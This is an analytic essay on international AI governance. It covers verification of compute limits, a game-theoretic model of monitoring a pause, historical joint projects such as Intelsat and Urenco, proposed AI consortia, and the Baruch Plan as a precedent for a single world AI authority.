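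Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues doubt that all owners would report them, and point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship up to two million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1.5% of those, 30,000 chips would be missing, enough to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a day.

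A registry exposes less than the other technical checks because it contains no models or code, but it would still be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, though each could retaliate if the other used the information.

### Data centres seen from outside

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, infrared images can show its heat, and electricity companies have records of how much power it uses. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, and those use about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars.

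Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. A government could put a data centre underground, under water or inside an ordinary-looking factory, or spread the work over many smaller sites. Hiding it would cost more and involve more people who might reveal it. Few companies, for example, have built a data centre under water. Satellites can be used now and expose almost no additional secrets, but even perfect images don't show what the chips are computing.

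### Work declared and sampled

Inspectors could check a declared training run by rerunning random stretches of it and seeing whether they get roughly the same result. If the owner has faked 5% of the stretches, inspectors who rerun 60 have a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. If the owner has faked only 1%, the chance falls to 45%. Inspectors also have to recognise the fake, and a clever owner might invent records of a run that never happened and still pass. Researchers have proposed extra tests against this but have not fully solved the problem.

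Inspectors need the code, the data and saved copies of the model for the reruns, and these are the owner's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the reruns on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that the inspectors supply and operate while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The output could be a single word, pass or fail. The INF missile sensor worked on the same principle, but unlike the sensor, the cluster would hold a copy of what it was checking.

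Reruns can't reveal a job that the owner never declared. To find one, inspectors would measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. A measurement error of 5% could let the owner hide a banned training run. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and 5% of that is about 1.5 × 10²⁴, more than MIRI's draft allows for any training run. The same sensors would be accurate enough for a limit a hundred times higher.

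Network taps could be more exact, because they would record a sample of the data that chips send one another. To cover all of this traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that links the chips, and owners who encrypt the data would have to share the keys. A tap or a sensor could hide a spying device, so both sides would have to agree on a simple design and take apart randomly chosen devices. One device per chip would mean making and installing millions of them. Using fewer would cost less but make the measurements less accurate.

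### Chips that report on their owners

The chips could keep the records themselves. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved basic software, which could sign a record of every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without either party seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

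This layer could give the most direct view of what a chip is doing, but it relies on a device that the suspect owns and that the suspect's ally may have made. Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

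Chips could also limit use directly, for example by slowing down unless their licence is regularly renewed. This would make a stolen or hidden chip much less useful. It would also let whoever issues the licences cripple a rival's AI industry, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept from the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, or that the host should issue the licences while inspectors watch.

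### Staff and spies

People who work on AI are the easiest source of evidence to start with. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and both leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme would show employees parts of what their employer had declared, arrange regular private meetings with inspectors, and perhaps pay for accurate reports. Inspectors could also use interviews to learn things from people who never meant to reveal anything.

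It is unclear how well this would work. A government could use a small group of vetted people and watch them closely, and an engineer on a secret military project would risk prison by reporting it. Fewer people will probably need to know about such a project as AI takes over more of the research.

National intelligence services don't need the host country's permission to gather information, and they have found several of the secret nuclear sites that inspectors missed. But a government can rarely publish how it knows something, so other countries may not believe its claims.

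The six layers offer less protection than their number suggests, because some of them can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If they failed independently, a violator would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and human spies together. If those three layers always fail together, the chance of escape rises to about 6%. If the technical layers also don't work, as is the case today, it rises to 50%, which is why research on them matters. People and technology can also protect each other, since tampering with millions of chips would take many people, any of whom might report it.

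### Why weapons on a few chips are harder to check

Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme. Checking it would mean inspecting ordinary computers as well as data centres, and small jobs fall within the measurement error. The software that chose the target in Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap computer that would not be in any chip registry and that satellites could not find.

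Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and trace the wider problem to two causes. Military use can be hard for outsiders to tell from civilian use, and a technology can be so widely used that inspecting it would expose other secrets. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but they are fairly isolated, so a government can admit inspectors without revealing much about the rest of its forces. Warships share shipyards with many other vessels, but they are easy to recognise, so rivals could limit them without inspections. Military AI has both problems, because its purpose lies in the software and armies will use it for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe put it in a "dead zone" with cyber weapons and drones, where states almost never reach agreements.

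Their pessimism applies less to a cap on large training runs. If the cap covers every run above a certain size, inspectors don't have to decide whether a run is military. They can measure something physical, though they still have to protect the host's secrets.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that military AI has no equivalent yet of the neutron detector. They propose testing whether limits on compute would reduce the risks of military systems in particular. Such limits may be worth trying for large systems that help plan campaigns, but the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that they would do little about small weapons. Vaynman and Volpe would instead regulate behaviour, such as what an army attacks and how. Investigators can check this from wreckage and witnesses, but only after the damage is done.

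### How long inspectors would have

Detecting cheating is useful only if the honest side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it had been getting about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's advances and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

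Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner. Catch-up time falls to 5.74 months by month 24, although neither side's best model has changed.

This model adds monitoring to the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly breaks the agreement and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

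Let *w* be the catch-up time in months and *m* the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance that a breakout goes undetected for *w* months is e^(−*mw*), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average. Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when *mw* is 0.383 or more, which means at least a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time.

Monitoring at this rate costs each country 27*m*. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This means *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a minimum response window of 6.89 months.

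| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (up to 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, at least one side does better by refusing to pay for the agreement, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

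If monitoring costs half as much, the minimum window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then the pause is so close to its planned end that a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, the minimum window rises to 13.79 months. That is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

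| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The honest side needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The honest side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both sides do, and verify, the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

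With a 32% chance of detection, about two in three attempted breakouts would succeed. That chance of detection deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it would not reassure a nervous government. Catching 90% of breakouts from the first day would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

Gan assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and the values that the two governments place on survival and control are not based on evidence. When Gan varied five of the other inputs one at a time, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute moved the date most. The results also depend on the assumed risks. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's own simulation of the race gives 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart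 the race, so its threat to restart it is not credible, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the simulation the leader restarts at the end of the pause and still finishes first. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead. The model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections expose. Including that danger, which Coe and Vaynman describe, would increase the burden of monitoring and shorten the agreement.

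In the model, catch-up time falls only because both countries keep adding chips, so negotiators could stop the fall by agreeing to freeze new chips. But a freeze would also deny chips to every hospital, bank and university that wanted more, and Baker and colleagues call limits on chip production a costly option for that kind of delay.

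## Building the technology together in an international project

In a joint project, several states build a technology together, so each member's engineers see the others' work from the inside, rather than from outside as inspectors do. Countries that do not join remain free to build the technology themselves.

A joint project is supposed to weaken a race in three ways. A state that owns part of the result loses less if somebody else finishes first. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this has the same effect as lower enmity, so the leader can be more careful. Members also share safety research that each might otherwise skip to save time. And a separate national programme looks less attractive if it must compete with everyone else's combined money and staff.

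### The choices founders have to make

The founders of a joint project first choose its members, and a smaller group can reach agreement faster. The United States passed its law on communications satellites in August 1962 and signed an agreement with its allies founding Intelsat two years later. It had kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them there, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Including the main rival does more to calm a race, but it lets that rival see the technology up close.

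Members can contribute cash or parts. Supplying parts keeps jobs and know-how at home, which makes the expense easier to defend in parliament, but someone has to make the parts fit together. Members that contribute more usually get more votes. A leading state will not join if the others can outvote it on everything, but they will not keep paying for long unless they can sometimes outvote it.

The choice of site matters because the host country could seize the facility. Dividing the work among countries reduces that danger but slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train this way.

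Founders also decide whether members get the design or only the use of the product. In AI, a member could receive a model's weights or only send it questions. Sending questions exposes less to theft, but a member that relies on a service can suddenly lose access. Security gets harder with every member, because each brings its own staff and contractors.

The last choice is whether members may keep national programmes. Members with their own programmes will be tempted to keep their best people and discoveries at home. Banning these programmes would require inspecting the members, which brings back the problems of verification. Some proposals would also forbid anyone outside the project to build the technology.

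### Five projects and what became of them

| Project | Shares | Were members competing in this technology for military ends? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1954 | Members pay by national income and have one vote each | No |
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States 61% of votes, capped at 40% from 1973 | No, and the Soviet Union stayed out |
| Urenco, 1970 | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, a third each | No, though Britain had nuclear weapons |
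| International Space Station, 1998 | Russia owns its own section. In the rest, the United States has 77% of the research use | In rockets, yes, but the station has little military value |
| ITER, 2006 | European Union about 45% of construction, six others about 9% each | No |

European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them alone. Eleven countries began the work in 1952 and confined it to "purely fundamental" research, according to TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. The laboratory publishes its results and costs its members about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. After Congress cancelled an American collider in 1993, having spent about $2 billion on it, the United States agreed in 1997 to put $531 million into CERN's collider instead. But no government's safety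 depended on finding a particle first, and CERN still ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the best precedent for a project with one dominant member. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave COMSAT, an American company, 61% of the votes and the job of managing the system. Britain had 8.4% of the votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Each member paid the same percentage of the estimated $200 million cost as it held of the votes.

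For important decisions, such as the type of satellite, the Americans needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree too. If certain disputes lasted sixty days, however, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and those three countries were enough. Existing members' shares shrank as other countries joined, but newcomers could have no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share just above half.

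In return for these terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40% from 1973 and took management away from COMSAT. By then the satellites covered the world, and the United States had got the kind of satellite it wanted. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, until it lost customers to regional systems and then to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

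Intelsat did nothing to slow the arms race. Armed forces built their own satellites, and the clause on sharing inventions excluded rockets, which could also carry warheads. The founders could share the commercial part of the technology because it was separate from the dangerous part. The two are much harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany shared a dangerous technology through Urenco. They agreed in 1970 to combine their work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations but can also enrich it for bombs. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 to 1975, translated secret German designs and took what he had learned to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The centrifuges that the Stuxnet computer worm broke in Iran were derived from designs he stole. The three partners stayed at peace with one another, but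 their technology helped to start new arms races elsewhere.

Urenco still enriches uranium, and some of its arrangements are now stricter. French and American plants use its centrifuges as "black boxes", so the host country gets the enriched uranium but not the machine's design. Letting members query an AI model without giving them its weights would be similar.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a joint project whose members include the United States, Russia and China. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but the members did not sign the final agreement until 2006. They then expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start the reactor in 2016. The cost has passed €20 billion, and under the 2024 schedule research starts in 2034. One reason for the delays and higher cost is that members contribute mostly parts rather than money,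 because each wants to learn how to make them. Rival countries have accepted these problems because the reactor has little military use and may never produce cheap electricity. If an AI project moved this slowly, its members would leave to develop the technology in their own laboratories.

Among joint projects, the International Space Station has the best record of surviving conflict between its partners. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. The partners have spent more than $100 billion, most of it from the United States. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Russian official threatened to let the station fall, but the two countries agreed that summer to keep carrying each other's crews. Neither could easily run the station alone, because Russia had the engines that keep it in orbit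 and the United States supplied much of the electricity.

Cooperation on the International Space Station did not restrain the American or Russian military. In November 2021 Russia tested a missile on one of its own satellites, and the station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris. China was never a partner. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working with China without special permission, and China has built its own space station.

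### Three designs for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" is popular partly because it is vague. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five concepts behind it and no consistent view of what such a body should do. The table uses the blueprint in *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The other two designs are Belfield's allied partnership and the consortium in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

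| | "CERN for AI" | Intelsat-style consortium | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | United States and eight allies, with others free to buy in | United States, its allies and leading companies |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | Shares sold in stages | Perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Votes | A board of national representatives | By shareholding | Washington decides after consulting |
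| Site | One secure centre, with other work spread out | Half the computing in the United States | United States |
| Access | Open models at first, then licences, then a service for the riskiest | A service for countries that keep the rules | A service, or weights for licensed firms |
| Security | Sensitive work stays in-house | Weights encrypted and divided among founders | American security agencies |
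| Outside programmes | Continue | Members stop frontier training | Join once the project gets most of the best chips |
| China | Out | Invited, but not as a founder | Out |

### A "CERN for AI"

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success in AI. She announced money for "gigafactories", very large data centres. CERN's founders put it in Switzerland because the country was neutral, but a Commission spokeswoman said the AI version was aimed at EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

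The Centre for Future Generations wants a laboratory that could eventually build some of the most advanced AI in the world. The laboratory's budget would be small for that goal. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. The think tank replies that DeepSeek did well with modest resources, but DeepSeek has trailed the leaders by several months. A European project might do the same, which would help Europe's independence but give it little say over how fast the leaders go.

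Europe gained a stronger reason to want its own AI system in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, points out that allies lost access as a side effect of a domestic American worry about cybersecurity. Leicht would still prefer that middle powers negotiate secure access, because they are badly placed to compete at the frontier. A European project that did compete would add a contestant to the race.

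### Shares and votes in an Intelsat-style consortium

The founders of Forethought's proposed consortium would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train anything above 10²⁷ FLOP. Non-member countries that respected the same limit would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits, while those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade.

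The United States can take ordinary decisions alone, because it has 52% of the shares. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If their shares drop out of the count, the result depends on who buys the 23% left for sale:

| Holder | Share of profits | Votes if countries buy the 23% | Votes if companies buy it |
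|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries that keep the rules | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 23% | None |

If countries buy the 23%, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to make a major decision, which is nearly all that the other founders hold. If companies buy it, the United States has two-thirds of the vote by itself, and the only remaining check is the requirement that six founders agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement, so allies would want to restore it before signing.

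These terms let the United States keep most of the control. Sharing the cost is only a modest inducement, because the United States must also share the proceeds. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and success is worth $4 trillion. Countries that keep the rules share 10% of the proceeds without paying, so the United States pays 52/90 of the cost, about $0.58 trillion, for 52% of the proceeds. With a 50% chance of succeeding alone, it could expect a net gain of 0.5 × 4 − 1, or $1 trillion. To match that, the joint project needs a 76% chance of success, since 0.76 × 0.52 × 4 − 0.58 is also about 1.

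The allies can make the offer more attractive by making it harder for America to go alone. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. If the allies withheld such equipment and cut America's chance of succeeding alone to 35%, going alone would be worth $0.4 trillion. The joint project would then need only a 47% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how control of the supply chain could influence America more than an offer to share the cost. The threat would be difficult to make because, as Belfield notes, America's East Asian allies depend on it for defence against China.

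Forethought also tries to stop the United States from taking over once the project succeeds. Leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres, and decrypting the model would require six founders to agree. But the project must decrypt the model to use it, and half the computers would be on American soil. The members would renegotiate the arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members could make a similar bargain because they all expected the American lead to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, in which case Washington would have little reason to give up votes.

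*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes the simpler approach of letting people around the world buy shares in AI companies. This could be much quicker to arrange, and it would spread the profits. But the companies would still operate within rules set by a government, and foreign shareholders could do little if that government wanted the technology for its army.

### An allied partnership led by Washington

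Belfield's partnership would start with a single training run on chips ordered in advance. If it went well, the members would pay for a larger run every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips first, or only, to the project, and private developers would have to join it or build smaller models.

The allies would have no formal votes, but they could complain or leave, and Belfield thinks this would keep the United States close to what most of them wanted. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States developed the aircraft with partners who paid for different levels of access. That programme also shows how little protection a partner has, since the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, although Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards the aircraft.

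The wartime atomic bomb project is a worse precedent for allies. Britain handed over its research and sent scientists, but in 1946 the US Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that joins an AI partnership without voting rights would be wise to keep enough people and chips at home to build its own AI, which would weaken the joint project.

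Belfield rates his proposal as less feasible than a purely American project or leaving the work to companies. But he thinks it would be safer and more legitimate, because several governments would have to discuss the evidence before anyone took a large risk.

### What changes if China stays outside

A European project without China leaves the existing race as it is and may add another competitor. The other two designs would end some competition, mainly among American AI companies, which now rush to release models before each other. China would still be competing, but against a larger opponent.

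Pooling resources could make the allies more careful by extending their lead, but China's fear of the alliance could cancel that effect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so if both double, the leader is no more careful than before. Belfield expects China to be less afraid, because an American president would find it hard to secretly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. The project could also give China notice of training runs and edited safety results. But his design leaves the decisions to the United States, so China would have to trust that the allies could stop the Americans.

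Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join, but its plan offers China little. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would have only about 24% of the votes, including those from its part of the free shares, which is too few to block a major decision. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but instead set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small because Soviet satellite technology was well behind. But Chinese AI is only months behind, so a Chinese alternative would be a serious competitor.

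The United States and China could more easily share work with little military value, such as safety tests and equipment for inspectors. In Gan's model, shared and verified safety research made a pause last longer. Even this work is hard to keep free of military uses, since a method that makes a model follow orders reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Both countries would still run their own frontier programmes, so such a project would have to accompany a cap rather than replace one.

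## Placing AI under a single world authority

Countries outside a joint project are still free to build the technology themselves. Under a single world authority, only an international body could do the dangerous work or permit others to do it. The fullest attempt to create such an authority came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international body.

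### The plan to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on controlling atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. In March they set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

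The consultants began by trying to design inspections for a ban on atomic bombs, and decided that inspections alone would fail. Most of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want a job that was only policing, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching.

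So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and generate power with fuel leased from the authority. Making that fuel would also produce power, so the authority would own about half of all atomic power.

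Giving a world authority the sole right to mine uranium would make the inspectors' job much easier. They would not have to establish whether a government's mine was for peaceful purposes, because any mine not run by the authority would be a violation. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "danger signal" and wanted it to come early enough for other countries to act. They also proposed spreading the authority's plants around the world, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

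The United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants in stages, with the design of the bomb last. The consultants did not say when the United States should stop making bombs.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch rewrote parts of it first. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority. No country would be able to use its UN veto to escape punishment. He wanted speed because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

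Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing controls afterwards. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, gives his deadlines.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority owns and runs it | The same, but private companies keep more of the mining and refining | Stays in national hands |
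| American bombs | Given up in stages, with no date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Other countries decide, after a warning | Swift, with no veto | Each country passes its own law within six months |
| Checking | Mostly a by-product of running the industry | The same, with an early survey of uranium | A UN committee, subject to the veto |

The Soviet position later moved a little, at least on paper. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

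At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the commission admitted in May 1948 that it was deadlocked, and the talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. Governments created an atomic agency, the IAEA, in 1957 and gave it inspectors but no monopoly on atomic energy.

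### Why the plan failed

One explanation for Stalin's refusal of the Baruch Plan is that he was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This is good evidence, but Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin may have refused partly because he expected Washington to do the same.

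The American monopoly also made a deal less attractive in Washington. Groves of the Manhattan Project expected the monopoly to last for many years, and Byrnes thought the bomb gave him leverage in his meetings with the Soviets, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). As a member of Acheson's committee, Groves had signed the letter recommending the consultants' plan, but he thought the United States could safely give up the bomb only when somebody could enforce a ban on war itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope in the talks and continued them for propaganda. This explains why the United States never made a better offer, but does not show that Stalin would have accepted one.

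Others blame the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both at the start, after which Washington could decide whether to go on. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs during most of the transition. But Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Because only the United States had bombs, it was hard to find an order that left neither side exposed.

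The last explanation is mistrust, which grew quickly in early 1946. Western governments learned of a Soviet spy ring, and Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack. A physicist who advised their delegation expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". Mistrust helps explain why positions hardened, but Stalin had started his crash programme before most of these events.

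The veto probably mattered least, although it received the most attention at the time. The only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a veto at the United Nations could not stop other countries from fighting. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed this out in 1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. That fits the evidence better than any single explanation. The deepest causes were probably that Stalin wanted a bomb and Truman's officials wanted to keep theirs, since both governments continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. But historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, so the judgement about Stalin is less certain.

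Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan could have worked only in very different circumstances, such as if the Soviet Union had been content to be the junior power or if the two rivals had been roughly equal in strength. Equal strength would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI now than the superpowers were in 1946, since the American lead is a matter of months.

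In another way, AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. More nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

How far the idea got is somewhat encouraging. Within ten months of Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had officially adopted a plan to give them up. But some supporters of the plan, including Baruch, backed it only as long as the United States did not have to compromise.

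### What an AI authority would own and forbid

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's later draft treaty has the same limit but makes no exception for an international laboratory.

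Member governments would enforce the limit by ordering cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

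MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in a guarded laboratory, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the results, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

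Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and later combine them in a treaty.

The plan is weaker than the Acheson-Lilienthal report in one important way. MAGIC would own the most dangerous laboratory but not the raw material, which in AI is compute. Other companies would still have huge data centres for serving customers, so finding one would not prove a violation. Inspectors would again have to work out what the chips were doing, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted to avoid.

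A 2026 proposal would put most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which would coordinate AI development there. Any other large cluster would then be much more suspicious, like an unlicensed uranium mine. The disadvantage is that hospitals, banks and everyone else who wanted the most capable AI would probably depend on the organisation for it. The proposal relies on MAIM's threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to join.

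The new organisation would at first make decisions like the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951 to pool two industries that had supplied their wars. Its High Authority could take binding decisions by majority vote and fine companies. The Community is a more encouraging precedent than the Baruch Plan, but the six countries were not in an arms race with one another, and companies kept their mines and steelworks. When the High Authority asked in 1959 for emergency powers to deal with a coal glut, the member governments refused.

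Either AI body would also have less time to respond to a seizure. Baruch thought a government that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could start using it the same day, unless the weights were encrypted and the keys kept elsewhere. Spreading the sites among countries, as the consultants proposed for atomic plants, would put a copy of the model within reach of more governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an international AI monopoly would face some of the obstacles that have long defeated international control of atomic energy.

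### Would it be a world government?

Turchin and colleagues argue that an agency strong enough to control AI everywhere would amount to a world government for AI. It would have to search private buildings in any country, decide which research was legal, and overrule the most powerful states.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* plays down this difficulty. The campaign group, whose founder Andrea Miotti helped design MAGIC, agrees that the Baruch Plan failed because countries did not want to give up sovereignty, but it considers giving up this kind of power "largely symbolic". That is hard to accept, because the United States would lose real power if foreign officials could stop an American laboratory from training its next model.

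The Acheson-Lilienthal report shows that an authority can have a monopoly without being a government. The Atomic Development Authority it proposed would have had no army. It might have had to convince an international court that its suspicions were reasonable before searching a site where it had no right of access. If it found a violation, it would have raised the alarm and left the response to other countries.

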